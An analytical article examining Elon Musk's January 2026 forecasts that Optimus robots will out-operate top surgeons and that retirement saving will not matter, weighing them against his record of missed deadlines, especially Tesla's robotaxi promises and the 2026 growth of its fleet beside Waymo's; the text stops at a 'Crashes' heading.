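# Elon Musk's missed deadlines and his 2026 forecasts about robot surgeons and retirement savings

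## What did Musk forecast about surgeons and retirement?

Elon Musk runs Tesla, which makes electric cars, and SpaceX, which builds rockets and operates the Starlink satellites. He also founded the AI company xAI and controls the social network X. Tesla is developing Optimus, a humanoid robot for general physical work. Musk first showed prototypes in 2022 (The Independent), and he wants the robot to account for 80% of Tesla's value (Fortune, 2026).

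Musk often sets dates for what his companies will do, and he has missed many of them. In January 2026 he said that Tesla's Optimus robot would be a better surgeon than the best human surgeons in three years, and that people need not save for retirement because in 10 or 20 years it would not matter. Commentators responded by citing deadlines he had missed, including those for landings on Mars, the second-generation Tesla Roadster and a million robotaxis (driverless cars that carry paying passengers). Whether those misses are a good reason to dismiss the new forecasts depends partly on exactly what he predicted, and the press has reported conflicting versions.

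Musk made both forecasts in an interview on *Moonshots*, the podcast of Peter Diamandis, a physician and engineer who founded the XPRIZE Foundation. Diamandis and his co-host Dave Blundin talked to Musk for nearly three hours at Tesla's factory in Austin, Texas. They released the interview on 6 January 2026 but recorded it earlier. Musk called 2026 "next year", Diamandis cited a survey from mid-December, and Musk said he had just come from SpaceX's Monday engineering review. These details suggest they recorded it on Monday 22 December 2025, or the 29th at the latest, so the periods in Musk's forecasts run from December 2025.

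### The surgeon forecast

Musk had been describing what he calls universal high income, a future in which machines make goods so cheap that everyone can have what they want, and he cited medicine as one of the benefits. He said that great surgeons are scarce and take very long to train, and that doctors have limited time and make mistakes. Diamandis asked when Optimus would be a better surgeon than the best surgeons. Musk answered "Three years", then added that he meant three years "at scale", when there would probably be more Optimus robots "that are great surgeons" than there are surgeons on Earth. The timestamped transcript of Moonshots with Peter Diamandis' *Elon Musk on AGI Timeline* (2026) and a separate transcript from Singju Post agree on this exchange, which comes about 88 minutes in.

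He returned to the date twice. Half a minute later, he began to say how sure he would be about four years, but Diamandis interrupted to say that four or five years would be just as remarkable. Then, after an argument about how quickly several kinds of improvement in robots compound, Musk repeated that Optimus would "probably" be better than any surgeon in three years. Allowing some margin, he said, "Better than any human in four years." When Diamandis brought up five years, Musk replied that it would not even be close. The transcripts differ on who introduced the word "margin" (Blundin in the Singju Post version, Musk in the timestamped one), but Musk names four years in both.

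Musk's surgeon forecast therefore has two dates. He thought the end of 2028 was probable and gave the end of 2029 to allow a margin for error. A fair account would treat 2028 as his forecast, since he gave three years first and then repeated it, but would also mention the margin.

Diamandis concluded that people should not go to medical school, and Musk agreed, saying "Yes. Pointless." Musk then said the same of any form of education, except for people who want it for social reasons. He also said everyone would have better medical care than the US president receives now.

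Some press coverage changed the date. Fortune opened one report by applying the three-year deadline both to robots doing surgeons' jobs and to robots outnumbering surgeons, but a few paragraphs later it reported Musk as saying that robots would outnumber surgeons "By 2030". Another Fortune article, from 19 January, gave the date as "within the decade". Neither phrase appears in the exchange. Musk applied the three years to the larger number of robots when he said "at scale", so the deadline for that forecast is also the end of 2028.

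The year 2030 does fit an older forecast of Musk's. In April 2025 he wrote on X that robots would surpass good human surgeons within a few years and the best ones within about five, which would mean the spring of 2030. His January forecast was a good deal bolder, though an article quoted in *Latest Muttering by Musk*, a thread on the Motley Fool's discussion board, treats it as an echo of the April one. In the eight months between the two statements, Musk moved the date for beating the best surgeons about sixteen months closer. The April post was also about robots in general, including other companies' specialised surgical machines. In the interview he was answering a question about Tesla's own humanoid, and he added a claim about how many of them there would be.

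### The retirement claim

About thirteen minutes before the surgeon exchange, Diamandis asked who would buy all the goods that robots produce, and whether governments would have to tax companies and hand the money out. Musk replied with a "side recommendation" that people not worry about "squirreling money away for retirement", saying that "in like 10 or 20 years it won't matter."

Singju Post punctuates it that way, and the timestamped transcript also has a full stop after "retirement". Other outlets put the full stop elsewhere. *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*, a Fortune story (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), has "Don't worry about squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years", followed by "It won't matter" as a separate sentence. The words are nearly the same, but the punctuation changes the advice. With the full stop after "retirement", Musk is predicting that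 savings will no longer matter for anybody some time between the end of 2035 and the end of 2045. With the full stop after "years", he is telling people who will retire 10 or 20 years from now that their savings will be useless.

A woman of 55 might plan to stop working at 65, at the end of 2035. If Musk was talking about her retirement date, she can stop saving today. If he was talking about when savings will stop mattering, and that takes the full 20 years, she will first have to pay for ten years of retirement.

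Musk's earlier remarks favour the version in the two transcripts, though a transcriber's full stop can't settle what he meant. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Musk had already said AI and humanoid robots would make work "optional" within 10 to 20 years and make money irrelevant. In those remarks, the same 10 to 20 years clearly refer to when the world will change.

Musk also attached a condition to the claim, which many reports quote but few discuss. He said that "if any of the things that we've said are true", saving for retirement would be "irrelevant". Read literally, one true statement would be enough, and the three men had made dozens by then, including that AI could already do half of white-collar jobs. He more likely meant the forecasts of abundance taken together: more humanoid robots than people, more machine intelligence than human intelligence, and falling prices. On that reading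 the claim is close to true by definition, because nobody needs savings if everyone can have whatever they want, and the doubt is about whether that abundance will arrive.

Musk acknowledged that doubt. He had introduced universal high income by assuming "a benign scenario", and when Diamandis pressed him on how it would work, he said that "it's not like I got this all figured out". Shortly after the retirement remark, he said he did not know what would happen beyond the "event horizon", the point past which he thinks nobody can predict the effects of AI. These are large reservations for advice about a pension, but he did not qualify the advice itself, which was not to worry.

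### What Musk has said since

Musk made similar forecasts before and after January. In December 2025, he replied to a post by the investor Ray Dalio that there would be no poverty in the future and no need to save, according to InternetUA's *Маск закликав не накопичувати гроші на старість* (2026). In a later episode of Moonshots with Peter Diamandis, he said that money would stop being relevant "at some point in the future". He also expanded his medical forecast from everyone getting better care than the president to everyone getting better care than the richest person on Earth.

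In July, Musk said that money would be meaningless in ten years, according to the Austrian newspaper Heute in *Elon Musk* (2026). That month he also told The Economist that an age of abundance was the most likely result of AI, according to InternetUA. On 27 July he suggested that he would give away a lot of money before it became worthless, according to Novak (2026) in *How Much Charity Would It Take for People to Like Elon Musk?* At the White House in late September, he again called abundance and universal high income the most likely outcome, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*.

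At the end of October, a new wave of headlines announced that Musk had told people not to save, this time based on a new statement. A user on X had joked that coming abundance justified some questionable financial decisions, since most of it "won't matter in a few years anyway". On 29 October Musk replied that saving for the "distant future" was "pointless" because "super intelligent abundance" was coming. Dellinger (2026), in *Elon Musk, a Guy Who Destroyed the Future for Millions*, printed both posts and quoted the January interview separately. VnExpress, in *Elon Musk* (2026), also distinguished the posts from the interview, and added a 20 October podcast on which Musk had said that traditional currency would still exist but would no longer matter.

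Other reports combined Musk's old and new statements. Terzo (2026), in *Elon Musk, Worth More Than $900 Billion*, linked to the new post but said the change would come "within the next 10 to 20 years", a timeframe that comes from January and does not appear in the post. IBTimes UK, in *Billionaire Elon Musk Remarks That Saving Money Is 'Pointless'* (2026), stressed that the claim was conditional. That is true of the interview but much less obvious in the post, where Musk writes as if the abundance is coming. Noude (2026), in *Retraite : Elon Musk dit d'arrêter d'épargner*, published on 2 November, relied on the interview alone.

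Musk still held this view in October, but he did not make the forecast any more precise. Over the year he has given the timeframe as 10 or 20 years, ten years, "some point" and the "distant future". The January wording is still the best one to test because it has an outer limit.

### What would count as a hit

| Part of the forecast | Due | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Optimus is a better surgeon than the best humans | End of 2028, or end of 2029 with the margin | Optimus robots, working without a human operator, get better results than leading surgeons across the main kinds of operation |
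| More robot surgeons than human surgeons | End of 2028 | Optimus robots able to operate at a high standard outnumber the world's surgeons, of whom there are roughly a million |
| Saving for retirement does not matter | Between the end of 2035 and the end of 2045 | People who retire with no savings live as well as people who saved |

Musk's answer didn't include the requirement that no human operate the robot, but he could hardly object to it. If a surgeon steers the arms from another room, the surgeon is operating. Musk made the same distinction on Tesla's earnings call in July 2026, when he dismissed most popular videos of humanoid robots as scripted or remote-controlled and said that no humanoid could yet do general tasks on its own, according to ETtoday's *馬斯克：網紅人形機器人大多靠遙控或腳本* (2026).

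"Better" is harder to judge, because nobody keeps an agreed ranking of the world's surgeons, and raw death rates mislead because the best surgeons often take the sickest patients. A fair test would randomly assign similar patients to the robot or to leading surgeons and compare complications and survival. Success at a single procedure would not be enough. Musk himself pointed to LASIK, the eye operation in which a machine already guides the laser, but nobody would call that machine a better surgeon than the best humans. It may be much easier to tell if the forecast is wrong, since it will have failed on any reading if no Optimus has operated on a patient unaided by the end of 2029.

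Diamandis remarked that the robots would share one another's experience, so if one Optimus could operate superbly, others with the same hardware could run the same software. Checking the claim about numbers would then mostly mean counting the suitable robots Tesla had built. Musk conceded in the interview that manufacturing is "very difficult" and limits the pace. It is unclear whether a robot counts as a surgeon because it could operate or only if a hospital actually uses it. The remark about medical school can be judged only by whether the forecast comes true, since an American student who started a four-year course in autumn 2026 would graduate in 2030, after both dates.

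The vaguest words in the retirement forecast are "won't matter". Musk did not say in which countries, or at what standard of living. If robots made clothes and meals nearly free but rent still took most of a pension, people could disagree about whether he had been right. Because he gave a range of dates, nobody can call the forecast a miss before the end of 2045. Later in the interview, he said that "maybe" within five years, or by the end of 2030, everyone would have better medical care than anyone has today, with no scarcity of goods or services. The "maybe" means he could miss that date without having broken a promise, but if goods and care are still scarce by then, the ten-year version of the retirement forecast will have only five years left to come true.

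## How did commentators use his record against the forecasts?

Journalists were writing about Musk's missed deadlines before the interview came out. In late December, *How Elon Musk's Promises for Self-Driving, AI and Robots Clashed With Reality* (Wayt, 2025) described his long record of setting aggressive public deadlines that his companies then miss. Promises about robot manufacturing, robotaxis and AI models were added to that record in 2025. After the two forecasts came out on 6 January, most of the commentators who cited his record against them did so in half a sentence.

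### Who brought up the record

The Independent's *Elon Musk says AI surgeons will be better than humans*, which eWeek's *Elon Musk Predicts Robots Will Be Better Surgeons Than Humans* cited on 9 January, set the surgeon forecast beside Musk's earlier dates for Optimus. In 2022 he suggested that the first production models could be available in 2023, and in 2024 he gave 2026 as the target for selling the robots. The Independent drew no conclusion from these dates. In its article, Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, called the surgeon claim "not credible" on medical grounds.

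Caplan once came close to using Musk's missed deadlines against his forecasts. He said that robot drivers still could not take taxis or delivery trucks through city streets safely, and that surgery was "just as hard". Driverless cars are Musk's best-known late promise, but Caplan was comparing the technologies and did not mention Musk's promises. The comparison was also weak by then, because Waymo, Google's sister company, was already running driverless taxis in several American cities.

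On 13 January, Fortune mentioned in a clause that the Optimus robot had "missed ambitious production targets". Six days later, Rogelberg (2026) referred to the robot's "continuous production delays" in *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be*. Neither article said how much these delays should count against the forecasts.

The fullest list of misses appeared in News Ghana's *Elon Musk Says Medical School Will Be Pointless*, which cited four:

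- a man on Mars within 10 years, promised in 2011
- a second-generation Roadster, announced in 2017 with production to follow soon
- a million robotaxis by 2020
- full self-driving, promised for "next year" since 2016

News Ghana credited the list to unnamed "critics" and called the timelines "overly ambitious". It did not say that the surgeon forecast was wrong, or by how much. It also quoted a social media user who would trust a robot surgeon only once Musk's cars could handle a four-way stop.

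Gizmodo's *World’s Richest Man Says Don’t Bother Saving for Retirement* also used Musk's record against the retirement claim, citing his dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or surpass human abilities in general. In 2024 Musk expected AGI in 2025. By December 2025 he was suggesting 2026, and he repeated that date in the interview. The article advised readers to take his views on the subject "with a grain of salt". His AGI dates are more relevant to the retirement claim than a late sports car is, because the abundance he expects depends on very capable AI.

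On a savers' forum, in a thread called *Elon Musk Says Saving for Retirement Will Be ‘Irrelevant’ in 20 Years*, one member wrote "I hear he is really good at predictions" and pasted in the 2011 Mars forecast. That text also included Musk's worst case of 15 to 20 years, which runs to 2031, so the joke works only if the forecast is judged by its ten-year date. Musk's surgeon forecast similarly gave an early date with a margin after it, and anyone who judges it later will also have to choose between the early date and the end of the margin.

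Musk's record came up again after his July interview with The Economist. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*, describes a popular Reddit thread in which people argued about it, among other things. In September the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compared two of Musk's AI forecasts. In April 2024 Musk had guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. On 31 August 2026 he wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage, and most of the media*, argued that Musk had essentially just pushed back the date, and says he offered a million-dollar bet both times and got no answer. Unlike the earlier forecast, the newer one excludes tasks that involve "shaping atoms", which include surgery.

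### Critics who argued from medicine or economics

Many of the better-qualified critics relied on arguments other than Musk's missed deadlines. The former British politician Rory Stewart, quoted by News Ghana, listed reasons why Musk might be wrong about surgeons: reliability, cost, insurance, unions, public trust and the many parts of the job that do not involve a scalpel. Moneywise's *Elon Musk calls medical school 'pointless'* (2026) pointed out that in February Optimus could walk over varied ground, recognise its surroundings, and lift objects and sort them by colour.

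Schrager objected in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* (2026) that AI cannot suspend the basic laws of economics. Olivia Mitchell of the Wharton School called Musk's retirement advice risky because optimistic scenarios may not happen, according to the Pension Research Council's *Why Optimism Isn’t a Retirement Strategy* (2026). Geoffrey Sanzenbacher of Boston College doubted Musk's timeframe and called his message dangerous in Business Insider's *Elon Musk said retirement savings 'won't matter' in 20 years*.

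The economist Ioana Marinescu told Rogelberg that she agreed with Musk about where automation was heading but doubted his dates. She said that robots remain expensive and that, after two centuries of improving machines, engineers should expect each further step to be harder. Rogelberg had published a version of the article in November 2025, so Marinescu was probably responding to Musk's earlier remark that work would become optional.

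In Future Medicine's *Three Years to Redundancy?* (2026), a trainee surgeon argued from the record of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton rather than Musk's. Hinton predicted in 2016 that machines would replace radiologists by 2021. Britain's radiology workforce has instead grown by about 5% a year over the past five years, and Hinton has admitted that his timing was wrong. That precedent would count against a three-year forecast of robot surgeons whoever made it. The trainee was polite about Musk, writing that he "clearly knows a thing or two about frontier tech".

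Caplan's and Schrager's objections are largely separate from Musk's record of missed deadlines, which is itself a reason for caution. A reader who finds both convincing therefore has more reason to doubt the forecasts than either gives alone.

### The argument from the record

The commentators mostly left the steps of the argument for readers to fill in. Written out, it goes roughly like this:

1. Musk has often given public dates for ambitious technical goals.
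2. He has missed most of those dates, and when he missed, the goal came late or has not come at all.
3. The surgeon forecast and the retirement claim are statements of the same kind.
4. How well someone has done with one kind of forecast is a guide to how well he will do with the next one of that kind.
5. Musk's missed deadlines are therefore a reason to doubt his new forecasts.

Establishing "most" in premise 2 requires counting all of Musk's promises. A list of famous failures is not enough, because people remember the promises that went badly wrong and forget the ones he kept.

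Premise 3 fits the surgeon forecast much better than the retirement claim. Optimus, like the Roadster, is a Tesla product with a Tesla schedule. Whether people will need savings in 2045 also depends on taxes, rents and governments. Lichtenberg reports that the investor Vinod Khosla made this point in July, when he said that money would stop mattering by 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Musk's record of meeting deadlines for cars and rockets is very little help in predicting what a parliament will do with the wealth that robots create.

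There is also an ambiguity in the conclusion, because "doubt" could mean at least three things.

None of the commentators above concluded from Musk's record that Optimus will never outdo the best surgeons or that people will always need savings. Missed deadlines are weak support for either claim, since a late goal may still be met. A reply on X, quoted by Lichtenberg, came closest by calling the whole idea of abundance "beyond ridiculous", but its writer gave an economic reason, that police officers, doctors and nurses will not work for free.

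More commentators concluded that the date was too early. Walter Isaacson, Musk's biographer, had said some years before the interview that Musk's timelines were "always wrong by two or three times", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Goal Timelines Tend To Miss The Mark*. Another X user quoted by Lichtenberg thought Musk was often right in the end, but "about 10–15 years early". News Ghana's phrase about overly ambitious timelines and Marcus's complaint about the postponed date suggest a similar conclusion, although Marcus also had technical reasons for his doubts. The financial adviser Ted Jenkin, writing for Fox News, joked that technology advancing on schedule "would be a first", but he meant technology in general.

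Isaacson multiplies the time Musk promised, while the X user adds a fixed number of years. Their corrections therefore give quite different dates, although the two sound as if they agree.

| | Musk's date | Two or three times as long | 10 to 15 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimus beats the best surgeons | End of 2028 | End of 2031 to end of 2034 | End of 2038 to end of 2043 |
| Savings stop mattering, at the latest | End of 2045 | End of 2065 to end of 2085 | End of 2055 to end of 2060 |

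For the surgeon forecast, multiplying Musk's timeline gives an earlier date than adding years to it, but for the retirement claim it gives a later one. Neither commentator offered his figure as a careful estimate, so saying "he's always late" does not yet tell anyone what date to expect.

The remaining conclusion is that Musk's word adds little evidence. Someone who predicts every year that self-driving cars will arrive the next year will probably be right eventually, but the prediction doesn't help anyone tell which year it will be. On this view, the surgeon forecast could still come true, but hearing it should barely change a person's opinion, which should rest on evidence about robots and hospitals. Gizmodo's advice to take the forecast with a grain of salt fits this view, and the forum member's joke probably does too. Gizmodo also gave a reason to ignore Musk regardless of his record: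 outlandish claims bring in investors' money, so he has a motive to make them whatever he expects to happen.

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates holds a view that also casts doubt on the forecasts, though it doesn't rely on Musk's record. Fortune reported alongside the forecasts that Gates thinks AI is moving too fast for any expert to know whether it will replace workers in one year or in ten. If he is right, neither Musk's three years nor Caplan's "many, many years" deserves much weight. Isaacson's rule would also be doubtful, because it assumes that Musk's current forecasts will be late in the same proportion as his past ones.

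### "Who cares?"

Diamandis answered the charge of lateness before any critic could make it, saying in effect "who cares?" if the forecast took a fourth or fifth year (Singju Post). The X user who thought Musk was 10 to 15 years early made a similar, if backhanded, defence that Musk gets there eventually.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Musk said that, for quality of life, it is better to be optimistic and wrong than pessimistic and right. In defending a cheerful outlook this way, he conceded that the forecasts may fail.

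Diamandis has a point. Robots that outperformed every surgeon in 2030 would be astonishing, and a historian would hardly care that Musk had said 2028. His reply also counters the view that the missed deadlines prove robot surgeons are a fantasy. But he was forgiving a delay of one or two years, and the critics had much longer ones in mind. News Ghana, for example, listed a self-driving promise that was already about ten years old. Diamandis also assumes that the robots will arrive, which is part of what the critics dispute.

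Its main weakness is that Musk gave advice about medical school and saving along with his dates. An enthusiast like Diamandis loses nothing by waiting, but someone who follows the advice has to live through the delay.

An American student who starts medical school in autumn 2026 and graduates in 2030 needs at least five more years of residency to become a general surgeon, so she would qualify in 2035 at the earliest. If Musk's forecast takes three times as long as he said, Optimus overtakes the best surgeons at the end of 2034, just before she qualifies, and his advice will look good. If his forecast is 15 years too early, she gets about eight years of practice first. If the robots take 40 years, she has a whole career. To decide, she therefore needs to know how late Musk will be, not just that he is usually late. Even robots that operate better than people would not immediately replace all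 hospital surgeons, for the reasons Stewart lists. The trainee in Future Medicine told applicants that a surgical training post would be there for them at the end.

A worker deciding whether to save is more exposed. Suppose he was 40 at the end of 2025 and plans to retire at 65, at the end of 2050. If savings stop mattering by the end of 2045, he loses nothing by spending his money now. If that happens ten years late, he has five years of retirement to pay for, and if it takes twice as long as Musk's outer limit, he has fifteen. He would realize the forecast was wrong only gradually, at an age when it is hard to catch up. Jenkin estimated that a 40-year-old who stopped saving for ten years could easily miss out on hundreds of thousands of dollars in retirement income.

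The Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a shocking message on 401(k)s and Social Security* (2026) also argued that telling people not to save is safe only if abundance arrives exactly when and how Musk expects. Musk partly conceded this in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026). After predicting that money would not matter in 2036, he added, "I guess between now and then you'll need money, sure."

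## What became of the million robotaxis?

Musk promised the million robotaxis on 22 April 2019, at an event where Tesla explained its self-driving plans to investors. According to Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day*, he asked the audience to think ahead a year, or perhaps a year and three months, and then said "next year for sure, we will have over a million robo taxis". That gave him until the end of 2020. Critics often shorten the promise to "a million robotaxis by 2020", as News Ghana did, which makes the deadline sound up to a year earlier than it was. *Elon Musk promises fleet of 1 million Tesla ‘robotaxis’ in 2020* also uses "By 2020" in its summary, although it prints almost the same sentence from Musk as Inverse does.

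Musk expected driverless Teslas in 2020, but "not in all jurisdictions because we won't have regulatory approval everywhere", and he said that approval would come at some point that year. That caveat limited where he expected the taxis to run, but it doesn't excuse there being none anywhere that year.

It is less clear what he would have counted as a robotaxi. Bloomberg News' *Musk* (2019) understood him to mean a million Teslas that could fully drive themselves by the middle of 2020, which their owners could then add to a shared taxi network. The Truth About Cars' *Horses and Guinea Pigs* (2019) quotes him in the same passage on "over a million cars" with the self-driving software. On this more generous reading, the cars only had to be able to work as driverless taxis, even if nobody used them that way.

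A million robotaxis sounds less strange given that Tesla was already putting its own self-driving chip into every new car. Musk said that only the software was missing, and that by mid-2020 it would be so reliable that "no one needs to pay attention", according to a TechCrunch passage reposted in Slashdot's *Tesla Plans To Launch a Robotaxi Network In 2020* (2019). Owners would send their cars out to earn fares, and Tesla would keep 25 to 30% of the revenue. Where too few owners joined, Tesla would supply its own cars, according to Smart Cities Dive. Tesla estimated that each car would bring in a gross profit of $30,000 a year. When someone asked about some of the figures in the presentation, Musk answered, "We just randomly threw some numbers on there", according to a reporter quoted by The Truth About Cars.

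Tesla sold about 1.2 million cars from 2017 to 2020, so the vehicles more or less existed, but they lacked software that could drive them unsupervised. A working update would have turned a million of them into robotaxis within weeks, but Tesla still had no robotaxis at the end of 2020. That October, it had released a test version to a small group of owners, who had to watch the road and be ready to take over. In the same month, Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, so regulators in at least one state were already allowing what Musk had promised.

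### A decade of self-driving deadlines

Tesla began selling an option called "Full Self-Driving Capability" (FSD) in 2016 but told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, according to Deccan Chronicle's *elon musk on teslas self driving capabilities*. Musk has been giving dates for when the cars will drive themselves ever since. In the table, the deadlines from December 2017 to January 2019 come from Inverse's timeline, and the later ones come mostly from Tesla's earnings calls and Musk's public appearances.

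| Date | What Musk forecast | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | A Tesla drives from Los Angeles to New York without anyone touching the controls | End of 2017 | Missed. An owner reported a coast-to-coast trip without taking over around the end of 2025, but he sat at the wheel throughout |
| December 2017 | Self-driving is safer than a human driver | End of 2020 | Missed. Drivers still had to supervise |
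| February 2018 | The coast-to-coast drive | May to August 2018 | Missed |
| November 2018 and January 2019 | Full self-driving | End of 2019 | Missed |
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis | End of 2020 | Missed. There were none |
| July 2020 | The basic functions of a car that can drive itself anywhere | End of 2020 | Missed |
| January 2021 | The car drives itself more reliably than a human | End of 2021 | Missed |
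| January 2022 | Full self-driving is safer than a human | End of 2022 | Missed |
| July 2023 | The software is better than a human driver | End of 2023 | Missed |
| October 2024 | Customers' cars drive unsupervised in Texas and California | End of 2025 | Missed |
| October 2024 | Tesla produces the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi | Before 2027 | Kept. The car entered service in September 2026 |
| January 2025 | Paid rides in Austin in cars with nobody at the wheel or supervising from inside | June 2025 | Partly kept. Rides began in June with a safety monitor aboard |
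| July 2025 | Robotaxis available to half the US population | End of 2025 | Missed |
| January 2026 | Robotaxis "very widespread" in the United States | End of 2026 | Still open, but in early December most were in Texas and Florida |

In July 2023 Musk told investors he was "the boy who cried FSD". He admitted that he had been wrong before and might be wrong again, but on the same call he forecast that the software would be better than a human by the end of the year. His candor doesn't seem to have made him more cautious about dates.

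The table leaves out many of his statements, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate. It does show a change in what he was forecasting. Until 2023 he mostly gave a date for solving the whole problem, usually within a year or so, and he missed every one. The two forecasts that came true, wholly or in part, were about a particular factory product and a service in a single city, and Tesla was already working on both.

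### Why the plan slipped

Software that drives well under supervision can still be far from ready to drive alone. Suppose, as an invented example, that it makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles. An owner who drives 30 miles a day would have to step in about once every 11 months and would probably think the car was superb. A million robotaxis driving 150 miles a day each would make 15,000 such mistakes every day, with no driver to correct them. Musk could therefore be sincerely impressed by his own car and still be years away from removing the driver.

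The mistakes that remain also get harder to remove, because they come from very rare situations, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light or a mattress on a motorway at night. Engineers may need millions of miles of driving to collect enough examples of just one of these situations, and there are thousands of them.

Tesla uses driving data from its customers' cars to train a neural network end to end, so that the network learns to turn camera images directly into steering and braking. *Cybercab Scale-up* (Paxton, 2026) describes this as a bet that Tesla can spread to new cities much faster than Waymo. Paxton sees some evidence for it, since Tesla's driver-assistance software already works in many countries, and Wayve, a company with a similar approach, once drove through 90 cities in 90 days. But driving tolerably in 90 cities doesn't show that a system can drive almost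 perfectly in one, which a taxi with no driver must do.

Many critics blame the delay on Tesla's decision to rely on cameras alone, which they worried would fail in glare, fog or darkness. Waymo's cars also carry radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and works in the dark. Musk called lidar "a fool's errand" at the 2019 event, and Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021. Tesla's cars now carry passengers with no employee aboard, so cameras alone can evidently support some driverless service. It is harder to say whether lidar would have got Tesla there sooner, because Waymo also started years earlier and chose its streets more carefully.

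The computer was a clearer problem. In January 2025 Musk acknowledged that Tesla would have to replace the 2019 self-driving computer in the cars of customers who had bought FSD. The original plan assumed that those cars needed only a software update to become robotaxis, but even five years later an update would not have been enough.

Regulation explains less of the delay than one might expect, though it does affect where Tesla operates. Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the vast majority of the company's robotaxis are in Texas and Florida, which restrict driverless cars less than other states do. But Texas passed a permissive law in 2017, and Tesla did not carry its first robotaxi passengers there until 2025.

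### From a dozen cars to the Cybercab

Tesla opened the Austin service on 22 June 2025 with 10 to 12 Model Y cars. An employee sat in the front passenger seat of each as a safety monitor, although Musk had said in January that there would be no one in the cars. A month later he said that, if regulators agreed, Tesla would probably offer rides to half the US population by the end of the year.

That December, the press reported that the Austin fleet had roughly 30 cars, still with safety monitors. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla's other market, an employee sat in the driver's seat. Tesla served only parts of the two metropolitan areas, which together have about 10 million people, or 3% of the U.S. population.

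The service grew much faster in 2026. Tesla's safety report counts miles driven with no safety monitor aboard since 22 January. The total had passed 380,000 by Tesla's July earnings call, according to *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026). *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reported that it had passed a million by 3 September. It was close to two million by the end of that month, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026).

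On 3 September Tesla also put its first Cybercabs into service in Austin. The Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so a monitor in the car could not take over in the usual way. By early December Tesla was also running it in Dallas and planned to start in Miami on 10 December (Kothari). Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, had said on the October earnings call that the Dallas launch would happen the next month, which was roughly right.

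On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes that the company did not say whether this included supervised miles or tests before paid rides began. Tesla's count was about 3.1 million miles on 18 October, according to a DoNews summary of its first robotaxi safety report. To reach 10 million with nobody supervising from inside, the fleet would have had to average more than a million miles a week after that date, about twice its previous best week. That is possible, since weekly mileage was growing by more than 10% a week, but it is safer to treat the 10 million as a mixture until Tesla explains it.

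### How many cars are there?

Counts of the fleet measure different things. IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026) reported that on 17 November Tesla had 1,507 driverless vehicles on the Texas register, of which 773 were Cybercabs and the rest Model Ys. Waymo had 1,321. Tesla then registered 285 Cybercabs on Thanksgiving, bringing its Cybercab total there to 1,107, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Cybercab得州注册量突破1000辆，感恩节单日注册285辆创纪录* (2026).

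A company can register a car well before it carries a passenger. Hale (2026) noted in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* that riders had logged only 518 of those cars. Riders will miss some working cars, however. Kothari puts the whole fleet at more than 1,300 vehicles, citing Robotaxi Tracker, a site that combines public data with sightings. That is probably the best estimate of the fleet, but it is not a count of cars operating without a supervisor aboard.

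Tesla's mileage gives a rough idea of how many of its cars drive without a safety monitor. According to Lambert's *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (2026), these cars drove 558,000 miles in their best week up to late October. Dividing Waymo's weekly mileage in spring by its fleet size in September gives roughly 1,100 miles a week per car. At that rate, about 500 cars could have done all of Tesla's unmonitored driving. The real number could be higher if Tesla uses each car less, and it has presumably risen since.

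The cars are also spread unevenly. Tesla's safety report covers seven cities in Texas, Florida and California, but 438,000 of those 558,000 miles were in Austin. Dallas had the second-highest mileage, and from 11 November the Model Ys there ran all day with nobody in the driver's seat (IT之家). *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (Lambert, 2026) found only 34 cars in Houston, where Tesla had just enlarged its service area on the map.

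### The comparison with Waymo

In October Musk said that the race with Waymo "was never a real contest". He was replying to a chart that showed Tesla driving 438,000 miles in a week in Austin and Waymo driving 406,000. Lambert explains that the chart is misleading because it compares Tesla's best week ever with Waymo's weekly average for April to June. Waymo's figure is older because the company publishes its data about three months late. The comparison also covers only Austin, and the national figures are very different.

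| | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Cars in the fleet | More than 1,300 (December) | At least 3,600 (September, estimate) |
| Miles a week with no driver or monitor aboard | 558,000 (best week up to late October) | 3.9 million (average, April to June) |
| Total miles with no driver or monitor aboard | About 3.1 million (by 18 October) | 271.3 million (by the end of June) |
| Markets | 7 cities (October) | 13 or 14, depending on how one counts (September) |

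The estimate of Waymo's fleet is the sum of Bloomberg's figures for each city, which Herger (2026) lists in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*. San Francisco has the most cars, with more than 1,200, and Los Angeles has more than 900. Herger counts 13 metropolitan areas with a commercial service, while Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counts 14 cities.

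Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. That was 50% more than a year before. But rides for the whole quarter fell 3% from the previous quarter, and Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their California miles without a passenger.

Tesla is catching up from a long way behind. Waymo needed ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles (Kothari), and Tesla announced the same total less than 18 months after opening in Austin. The comparison overstates Tesla's progress if Tesla's total includes supervised miles, and Tesla also started after Waymo had shown that driverless taxis were possible. Still, Tesla's service is growing very quickly. It opened with 10 to 12 monitored cars in June 2025 and had more than 1,300 by December 2026,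 some with no supervisor aboard.

### Crashes

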